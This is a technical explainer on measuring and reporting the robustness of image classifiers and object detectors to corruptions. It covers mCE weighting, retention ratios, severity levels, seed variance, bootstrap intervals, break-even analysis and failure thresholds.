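For image classifiers, the usual average is the mean corruption error (mCE), which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\mathrm{mCE} = 100 \times \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

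AlexNet itself scores 100, and lower is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes easy and hard corruptions comparable, but it also weights them unequally. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) lists AlexNet's error rates as 0.565 on brightness and 0.923 on impulse noise, so one point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. The weights implied by the full list total 26% for brightness, JPEG compression and elastic transform, and 17% for the three noise corruptions. Each group would have 20% in a plain average.

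The weights depend on the reference model. ResNet-50's error is about 0.32 on brightness and 0.77 on impulse noise, so with it as the reference, a point of error on brightness would count about 2.4 times as much as a point on impulse noise.

The choice of reference model can change which model scores better, as this invented example shows. Models A and B are tested on two corruptions. In each of the last two columns, their errors are divided by those of a different reference model and then averaged.

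| Model | Error on corruption 1 | Error on corruption 2 | Plain average | Reference errors 0.50 and 0.90 | Reference errors 0.80 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.633 | 0.688 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.440 | 0.667 | 0.650 |

A wins with one reference and B with the other, although their own errors do not change. A's error is 0.10 lower than B's on corruption 1, and B's is 0.12 lower than A's on corruption 2. If the reference's errors on the two corruptions are $r_1$ and $r_2$, A wins when $0.10/r_1 > 0.12/r_2$, that is, when $r_2$ is more than 1.2 times $r_1$.

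A plain average has the same problem, since equal weights are also a choice. A fixed reference keeps results from different papers comparable, but only if they all use the same one. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula with an unspecified baseline in place of AlexNet, so readers need to check which model a paper used. Neither method accounts for how often a camera will encounter each corruption.

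### How detection benchmarks normalise their scores

For COCO-C, Michaelis and colleagues average a detector's scores over all 75 conditions with equal weight, then divide by the detector's own clean score, rather than a reference model's score, to get the retention ratio. Dong and colleagues do the same for 3D detectors, but report the share of the clean score lost instead of the share kept.

They also warn that their averages are not comparable between types of sensor, because corrupting the camera image can't affect a detector that uses only laser scans. On KITTI, laser-only detectors are tested on 19 corruptions, camera-only detectors on 12 and combined detectors on 24. Averaging Focals Conv's results over only the 19 corruptions also used to test PV-RCNN lowers its average from 71.9 to 71.3, which widens PV-RCNN's lead from 0.7 points to 1.2.

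*Robo3D* (2023), another 3D benchmark, does compare models with a reference, one version of the detector CenterPoint, whose score it sets to 100. Its clean score is the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with other measures of box quality.

| Detector | Clean score | mCE (lower is better) | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint-PP (reference) | 45.99 | 100.00 | 76.68% |
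| CenterPoint-LR | 49.72 | 98.74 | 72.49% |
| CenterPoint-HR | 50.31 | 95.80 | 75.26% |

CenterPoint-HR has the best mCE and the reference has the best ratio, which can happen with any two detectors whose clean scores differ. The mCE also makes their difference on corrupted data look small, apparently because it is calculated from large errors. The published figures fit an error of 100 minus the score, which ranges from 49.7 to 54.0 for the three detectors even on clean data. CenterPoint-HR's average corrupted score is about 7% higher than the reference's (37.9 against 35.3), but its mCE is only 4% lower.

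### Severity levels of unequal strength

Averaging over severities 1 to 5 would be easier to interpret if each level meant the same amount of damage. Becker and colleagues checked this in their taxonomy study with the COCO-Degradation benchmark, which applies 59 degradations at five levels to COCO's 5,000 validation images, making almost 1.5 million test images. Nineteen are the fifteen standard and four validation corruptions. Another 24 come from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 imitate failures of the camera or the system behind it, such as a damaged sensor or a memory fault.

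For each degradation and level, they compared the degraded images with the originals using PSNR (the pixel measure from the restoration tests), SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. These are some of the LPIPS values, where higher means a stronger change:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
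|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| JPEG compression | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.416 |
| Pixelation | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.295 | 0.340 |
| Elastic transform | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

By this measure, JPEG compression at level 5 is about as strong as Gaussian noise at level 2. Elastic transform is stronger at level 2 than at level 5, also by PSNR and SSIM. A detector's score on elastic transform may therefore rise from level 2 to level 3, but this doesn't mean that the detector handles heavier distortion better.

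Some of the image-quality degradations are more irregular. A linear contrast change gives a PSNR of about 0.9 decibels at levels 1, 2 and 4, but 37 and 31 decibels at levels 3 and 5. A value as low as 0.9 means the image is almost completely different from the original. Five of the 24 degradations have a PSNR of 50 decibels at every level, which Becker and colleagues associate with images that barely changed or a measure that has reached its limit. If those five leave the images unchanged, including them shrinks the average drop over the 24 by about a fifth.

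Rescaling the levels until the measured strengths match would not reliably make the corruptions equally difficult. At level 5, the brightness corruption changes the pixels more than Gaussian noise does (9.4 decibels against 10.6, where lower means more change), but AlexNet's average error is 0.565 on brightness and 0.886 on Gaussian noise. Becker and colleagues therefore use the measurements to describe the images, not to predict how a network will perform. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* avoids averaging over levels by testing only at severity 3, but level 3 is still much stronger for some corruptions than for others.

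Elastic transform also has the labelling problem mentioned earlier, since the boxes stay in place when parts of the image move. If it shifts a dog sideways by a fifth of the dog's width, a perfect box around the shifted dog passes only four of COCO's ten IoU thresholds. Part of the drop in score is therefore label error. This error can lower the scores of precise detectors the most, since a loose box would have failed the strict thresholds anyway. An evaluator can move the boxes with the image or publish the average both with and without elastic transform.

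### Scores near zero

AP can't fall below zero, so a detector that starts low has little to lose. The camera-only detectors on KITTI are an extreme case. The "scale" corruption in this table changes the sizes of objects:

| Detector | Clean AP | AP under scale | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOKE | 7.09 | 0.13 | 6.96 |
| PGD | 8.10 | 0.15 | 7.95 |
| ImVoxelNet | 11.49 | 0.33 | 11.16 |

All three detectors fail almost completely. ImVoxelNet has the largest drop only because it had the highest clean score, so SMOKE's smaller drop does not make it more robust.

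Scores of zero also shrink the average difference between detectors. If one detector is 5 points better than another at levels 1 and 2 and both score zero at levels 3 to 5, the average difference is only 2 points. Adding more severe levels, where both would also score zero, would reduce it further.

Averaging percentage changes can give too much weight to corruptions where the baseline AP is close to zero. If a training method raises AP from 0.13 to 0.26 under one corruption and lowers it from 40 to 36 under another, the average percentage change is a gain of 45%, although the average AP has fallen by 1.9 points. It is safer to average the scores before calculating any percentage.

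Error rates can't exceed 100%, which limits how much each corruption can raise the mCE. A model's corruption error can't be higher than about 108 on impulse noise, because AlexNet already fails on 92% of those images, but it can reach 165 on JPEG compression. SqueezeNet, a small network, scores 105 on impulse noise and 134 on JPEG compression, with an mCE of 104.4. JPEG compression alone accounts for about half of its excess over AlexNet's mCE of 100.

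### Differences between training runs

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, so developers can repeat training with another seed to see how much the result depends on chance.

The effect can be much larger on corrupted images than on clean ones. D'Amour and colleagues showed this for classifiers in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the seed, and fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pre-trained weights. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The corruptions are at severity 5.

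| Network | Clean | Pixelation | Contrast | Motion blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 10.0 (0.7) | 60.7 (0.3) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 51.5 (0.8) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The standard deviation on pixelated images is 2.4 points, so two ResNet-50s trained with the same recipe will differ by more than 3.4 points about a third of the time. Clean accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on corrupted images, so a developer can't use it to find the robust models. The BiT models varied even though they shared pre-trained weights, which is especially relevant to detectors because they also usually start from pre-trained weights.

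Averaging over all fifteen corruptions should cancel some of the random variation, but not all. Yang and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 classifier with their filter-selection method and eight different seeds. Clean accuracy ranged from 68.2 to 68.5% (standard deviation about 0.14 points), while average accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2 to 37.6% (standard deviation about 1.0 points). All eight runs beat the ordinary network's 32.9%, so the method very probably helps, but the gain ranges from 1.3 to 4.7 points depending on the seed. They report a single score for the ordinary network, whose accuracy would presumably vary with the seed too.

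There is less evidence for detectors. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors on clean COCO images with three seeds each and found standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.15 AP. *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025) adapted a detector to Foggy Cityscapes and got scores of 46.9, 46.7 and 47.4. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.29, but the usual small-sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of runs, gives 0.36. That is more than twice the largest value in *Order Matters*, although the datasets and methods differ too much to attribute the difference to fog.

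Small training sets can produce far more variation. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a vision-language model to several small detection datasets. On a lacrosse dataset, the original run scored 24.1 AP and two repeats scored 11.0 and 13.2. Across eight datasets, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score.

The COCO-C tables of Michaelis and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues give one number per detector, with no spread. The 2.2-point gain from combined stylised training is probably too large to be due to chance, but gains of 0.5 to 0.7 points are less certain. Yang and colleagues found a gain for all seven detectors they tested, which would be unlikely by chance if the results were independent. However, several of those detectors have the same kind of backbone, and if they also started from the same pre-trained weights, chance variation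 in those weights could have raised all their scores.

#### How many runs are enough

Three or four runs per detector reveal large problems but support few firm conclusions. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) used four seeds and notes that even if one method wins all four times, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. A method would need to win six times out of six to get below the usual 0.05.

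A paired t-test, which also uses the size of the differences, can reach significance with fewer runs if the gain is similar in each run. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026) compared hand detectors over three seeds. One training method gained 8.7 points of AP50 on average, but the gain varied so much between seeds that it was not statistically significant. In another comparison, a gain of 1.7 points of AP was significant because it hardly varied.

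The two studies disagree about whether random effects cancel when both detectors use the same seed. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* assumes that they do. According to the waste-detection study, the runs still differ because different training images lead to different weight updates. That seems right when one detector is trained on clean images and the other on corrupted ones, so an evaluator should not expect much cancellation.

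### Intervals for scores and ratios

Even with fixed weights, a detector's score depends on which images are in the test set. The bootstrap estimates the resulting uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the existing one. An evaluator can use it to compare two detectors on COCO-C as follows.

1. Draw 5,000 image numbers at random from the 5,000 validation images, allowing repeats. Some images will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
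2. For each drawn image, take the clean version and all 75 corrupted versions, with the boxes that both detectors returned for them.
3. Calculate AP again for each detector and condition, then the corrupted scores, the ratios and the differences between the detectors.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Drawing the same images for both detectors makes the comparison paired. A crowded street scene is hard for both, so including it tends to lower both scores, and this effect partly cancels in the difference. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026) uses this design and gives each repeated copy of an image its own identifier, since the scoring software might otherwise merge the copies. AP also has to be recalculated from the boxes for each draw, because it is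 computed by ranking boxes from all images together, not by averaging scores for single images.

Keeping all versions of a photograph together when resampling matters just as much. *SPARC* (2026), a study of image search, does this with 5,000 resamples. *SNAP-UQ* (2025) instead resamples within each severity level, which suits a curve with one point per level. For an average over 75 conditions, independent draws would treat the 75 versions of one photograph as separate photographs, and the interval would be much too narrow.

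The middle 95% of the bootstrap scores is called a percentile interval. The "basic" bootstrap reflects this interval around the original score. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that in almost all cases the basic interval contains the true value less often than the percentile interval, so the percentile interval is the better default.

These intervals cover only the choice of images. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that including the variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model is better. If $\sigma_{\text{img}}$ is the bootstrap's standard error for the difference between two detectors, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ the standard deviation between training runs and $k$ the number of runs per detector, the total is roughly

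$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{img}}^2 + \frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k}}$$

With invented but plausible values of 0.3 and 0.5 points, the 95% interval is about ±1.5 points with one run per detector and ±0.9 with five. A gain of 2.2 points would exceed both margins, and a gain of 0.6 would exceed neither.

#### Why ratios are less certain than they look

A retention ratio contains two measured scores, and both are uncertain. If the clean score $P$ has standard error $\sigma_P$, the corrupted score $M$ has standard error $\sigma_M$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the ratio $R = M/P$ has a standard error of about

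$$\sigma_R \approx R\,\sqrt{\left(\frac{\sigma_M}{M}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_P}{P}\right)^2 - 2\rho\,\frac{\sigma_M\,\sigma_P}{M\,P}}$$

When the same photographs appear in both tests, $\rho$ is usually positive and some of the uncertainty cancels. D'Amour and colleagues found little correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy across training runs, so the two terms add for the uncertainty that comes from random seeds.

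A low clean score makes the ratio especially unstable. SMOKE's average corrupted score of 2.68 is 38% of its clean score of 7.09. If the clean score were off by half a point in either direction, the ratio could be as low as 35% or as high as 41%. For PV-RCNN, whose clean score is 84.4, the same error would move the ratio from 86.0% to only 85.5% or 86.5%.

Comparing the ratios of two detectors involves four uncertain scores. The simplest approach is to calculate both ratios and their difference within every bootstrap sample. Dividing the ends of one interval by the ends of another gives the wrong answer because it ignores the correlation between the scores.

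The same applies to differences in the drop. On COCO, the detector with combined stylised training drops 3.9 points less than the one with standard training. An interval for this difference that excludes zero would show that the standard detector loses more points under corruption, but not that the ranking of the two detectors reverses. To show a reversal, an evaluator needs separate intervals showing that the standard detector leads on clean images (by 1.7 points here) and that the combined one leads on corrupted images (by 2.2).

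## Choosing a detector and reporting the comparison

If one detector scores higher on clean and corrupted images alike, the choice is easy, whatever the ratios suggest. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime photographs from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC's real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. These are the AP50 scores of two of them:

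| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average of the four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 50.9 | 74.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 | 45.0 | 80.4% |

The study's Weather Robustness Index is the retention ratio under another name. It puts Faster R-CNN first and rates it "moderately robust", while YOLO11m counts as "moderately weak". But YOLO11m has the higher score in every column except the ratio, so no mixture of weather would make Faster R-CNN the better choice on average. (It did do better on trucks at night, but the test had only 22 of them.)

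When training on altered images raises a detector's score on corrupted images but lowers its score on clean ones, the choice depends on how often the camera will produce corrupted images.

### The break-even share

Suppose a share $p$ of the images in use is corrupted. A detector's expected score is then roughly

$$S(p) = (1-p)\,P + p\,\mathrm{mPC}$$

where $P$ is the clean score and mPC the corrupted score. If a new detector loses $L$ points on clean images and gains $G$ points on corrupted ones, switching to it changes the expected score by $pG - (1-p)L$. The change is zero at the break-even share

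$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

and positive above it. The denominator is also the difference between the two detectors' drops.

The shares in the next table are calculated from the scores of Michaelis and colleagues, who did not publish a break-even analysis. Each row compares a Faster R-CNN trained on stylised images, either alone or combined with ordinary ones, to the standard detector for the same dataset.

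| Training | Dataset | Clean loss | Corrupted gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | COCO | 1.7 | 2.2 | 44% |
| Combined | Cityscapes | 0.1 | 5.0 | 2% |
| Combined | Pascal VOC | 0.1 | 7.6 | 1% |
| Stylised only | COCO | 14.8 | −4.1 | never |
| Stylised only | Cityscapes | 7.9 | 2.5 | 76% |
| Stylised only | Pascal VOC | 12.5 | 1.4 | 90% |

On Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, combined training is worthwhile even if corrupted images are rare. On COCO, almost half the images would have to be corrupted for it to be worthwhile. If only 10% were corrupted, the standard detector's expected score would be 34.5 and the combined detector's 33.2.

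Stylised-only training scores lower than standard training on both clean and corrupted COCO images, so despite its high ratio, it does worse on any mix of the two. On Cityscapes, it does better than standard training once about three quarters of the images are corrupted, but combined training would still be the better choice.

Small errors in the scores can change the break-even share substantially. If the clean loss and the corrupted gain on COCO could each be off by half a point, the share could be anywhere from 31% to 56%. On Cityscapes, with a corrupted gain of 4.5 points, increasing the clean loss from 0.1 to 0.6 points would raise the share from 2% to 12%.

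The benefit of combined training also depends on the kind of corruption. On real snowy photographs from BDD100K, combined training gained only 0.6 points and lost 0.1 on clear ones, so the break-even share of snowy images is 14%. At night it gained 1.0 point with no loss by day, so it helps at any share of night images.

### What the expected score leaves out

AP on a mixed set of images is not exactly the weighted average of the separate APs, because the calculation ranks the boxes from all images together by confidence. Suppose a clean image and a foggy image each contain one dog. On the clean image, the detector returns a correct box with confidence 0.9 and a false one with 0.8. On the foggy image, it returns a correct box with 0.6 and a false one with 0.5. Each image has an AP of 100 by itself, because the correct box ranks first. In the joint ranking, the false box at 0.8 comes before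 the correct box at 0.6, and AP falls to 83.3.

*Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* (2021) calls this difference the decomposability gap, which is the average of the separate APs minus the AP of the whole set. The gap can also be negative. If the foggy image had a false box at 0.3 and a correct one at 0.2, and the clean image had only its correct box, the separate APs would average 75 and the joint AP would be 83.3. An evaluator who has the images can avoid the approximation by building a test set with the expected share of corrupted images and calculating AP on it.

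The formula also keeps the benchmark's equal weights, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by their approximate real-world frequency. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) notes that natural conditions vary widely in frequency and consequences.

When a report gives a separate score for each condition, evaluators can weight the scores to suit their own site. For example, a street camera might have clear air 80% of the time, light fog 12%, medium fog 5% and dense fog 3% (invented figures). With these weights, the average Foggy Cityscapes score is 34.6 for standard training, 35.2 for combined training and 27.9 for stylised-only training. Stylised-only training has an advantage in dense fog, but dense fog is too rare at this site to lift its average above the others.

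#### Missed objects and false alarms

A false alarm may make a car slow down unnecessarily, while a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision. AP does not account for these consequences. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) shows that detectors with the same AP can have different weaknesses.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, put the two errors on one scale:

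$$\text{cost} = \lambda \times \text{missed objects} + \text{false alarms}$$

A detector's cost per image can be written as $\lambda$ times its misses plus its false alarms, where $\lambda$ is the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss. This cost has been used to decide which boxes a frozen detector should keep, but it can also help choose between detectors. Suppose detector A misses 0.5 objects per image and raises 1 false alarm, while B misses 0.3 and raises 3. B has the lower cost if $0.2\lambda > 2$, so it suits a user who would accept more than ten false alarms to avoid a miss.

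Keeping the miss rate low produces far more false alarms in some conditions than in others. Taylor and colleagues adjusted the cut-off of a YOLOv8x separately for each condition so that it missed at most about 20% of objects. The detector then produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image on real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, but 43 to 117 on BDD100K's night photographs, which would make it useless for most purposes. With a cut-off chosen on clear days, it kept false alarms down but missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. A comparison meant to guide a purchase should therefore report misses and false alarms in each condition that matters, at the cut-off the system will use.

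### Setting a minimum performance

An average over corruption severities can hide the severity at which a detector becomes unusable. If a system needs a minimum performance to be safe, it may be better to report how severe the corruption can get before the detector falls below that minimum.

Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, recommend plotting performance against the size of the disturbance. They prefer models that tolerate a larger disturbance before their performance crosses the required threshold, even if those models make slightly more errors on clean data. If the minimum AP on Foggy Cityscapes were 25, the standard detector would pass in light and medium fog (30.2 and 25.1) but not in dense fog (18.7). The combined detector would pass at all three densities. The stylised-only detector would pass only in light fog,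 because it scores 24.7 in medium fog.

#### The first-failure measure

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, look for the failure point in each image separately. They add a condition such as fog to a clear image at increasing strength, from 0 to 100%, and record the lowest strength at which the detector's output changes. The output counts as unchanged if the class is the same and the new box still overlaps the original one by more than a set amount. The mean over all test images is the average first failure coefficient, or AFFC:

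$$\mathrm{AFFC} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \min\{\, i : M(\phi(x,i)) \not\approx M(x) \,\}$$

$T$ is the set of test images, $M(x)$ is the detector's output on image $x$, and $\phi(x,i)$ is that image with the condition added at strength $i$. Higher values are better.

The test applied seven weather and lighting effects from a program called Automold, in steps of 2.5%, to 60 dashcam pictures and 40 from COCO. All four detectors were pre-trained models, and one is identified only as "Detectron2", a toolbox with many detectors.

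| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Shadow | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
| Sun flare | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Brightening | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darkening | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Average | 71.9 | 43.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 |

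Faster R-CNN leads in every condition. Pettersen and Zhu treat its average failure point in fog, 70%, as the limit above which relying on the detector is dangerous. That limit is too high, because many images failed at lower strengths and the standard deviation is 18.4 points. If the failure points followed a normal distribution, half the images would have failed by 70% and one in twenty by about 40%. A safety limit should come from the lower end of the distribution, and Pettersen and Zhu themselves suggest that users may need the standard deviation as well as the mean.

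The search goes through the strengths one by one because a detector may fail at one strength and recover at a higher one. Becker and colleagues found that AP falls steadily as strength increases, but single images can behave differently from the average. With snow, all four detectors' confidence dropped sharply at the first 2.5% step and then gradually rose again. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this to the program that draws the snow, so the low snow scores may reflect the program as much as the detectors.

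A larger problem is that the measure compares a detector's output with its own output on the clear image, not with the correct labels. A detector that labels a van as a bus in both clear air and thick fog gets a perfect score. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "prediction-preservation", where the output stays the same, from "correctness-preservation", where accuracy against the true labels does not fall. The experiment also used only the best-recognised object in each image, so the detector could stop detecting a distant pedestrian long before the recorded failure.

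An evaluator can fix both problems by scoring the detector against the labels of all objects. The failure point is then the lowest corruption strength at which the detector finds less than, say, 90% of those objects at its operating confidence threshold. Hu and colleagues tested about 2,000 people on altered pictures of cars to decide how much alteration a system should tolerate, and required image classifiers to tolerate whatever people still could.

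A single failure limit for all situations may also be too simple. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested a driving planner, which predicts the car's path, under increasing camera noise. The planner tolerated more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but when noise changed its stated reasoning, large path errors followed in 11.8% of cases at stop signals and 2.9% in lane keeping. The same could be true of detectors, so a failure limit needs to come with a figure for how serious the failures are.

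#### First failures before and after weather training

Pettersen and Zhu also applied their measure to detectors that find cones around a racetrack. The baseline, which had no training on bad weather, averaged 83.9%. Its successor, trained on synthetic versions of the seven test conditions, averaged 89.6%, and the score under sun flare rose from 65 to 92.5%. Two further rounds of training brought no more improvement overall. In snow, however, the baseline scored 72.4%, while the best of the three weather-trained versions scored only 69.7%.

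The successor also trained on extra pictures of orange cones, so the two versions differ in more than weather training. All seven conditions appeared in training, so the gain is only weak evidence of improvement in unfamiliar ones. Each version is scored against its own output on clear images, so we can't tell from the averages whether weather training made the detector worse at finding cones in good weather.

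### A reporting table

A table can prevent most of these misreadings if it puts both detectors' scores next to the facts needed to interpret them. This example uses the COCO results of Michaelis and colleagues for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Entry | Standard training | Combined training | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean AP | 36.3 | 34.6 | −1.7 | not published |
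| AP on unseen corruptions (all fifteen) | 18.2 | 20.4 | +2.2 | not published |
| AP on seen corruptions | none tested | none tested | – | – |
| Retention ratio (secondary) | 50.2% | 58.9% | +8.7 points | not published |
| Training images | photographs | photographs and a stylised copy of each | stylised copies added | – |
| Pictures processed in training | about 1.4 million | about 2.8 million | twice as many | – |

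The differences in points come before the ratio because they show what a user gains or loses by switching detectors. The intervals are for these differences. For a detector trained on fog, the fog result would go in the "seen" row and the results for the other corruptions in the "unseen" row.

Each gap in such a table rules out a particular claim:

| If this is missing | The results cannot support the claim that |
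|---|---|
| Clean scores | robustness cost little accuracy, or paid for itself at a given share of bad images |
| The clean-trained detector's corrupted score | the training helped |
| Corrupted scores, with only ratios given | one detector works better than the other on bad images |
| Separate seen and unseen results | the gain extends to conditions absent from training |
| Training differences | the corrupted or stylised images caused the gain |
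| Intervals | a small difference would survive another training run or test set |
| Scores for each condition | the detector suits a particular site |

Only the ratio can be left out without loss.

In the COCO example, the missing intervals and the doubled training limit what an evaluator can claim. A fair summary would be: "The detector with combined training scored 2.2 AP higher on fifteen unseen synthetic corruptions and 1.7 AP lower on clean images. It processed twice as many images in training, which may explain part of the gain." "Stylised images make detectors 17% more robust" is based on the same data (58.9 is 17% more than 50.2), but it omits the loss on clean images and attributes the whole improvement to the stylised images.
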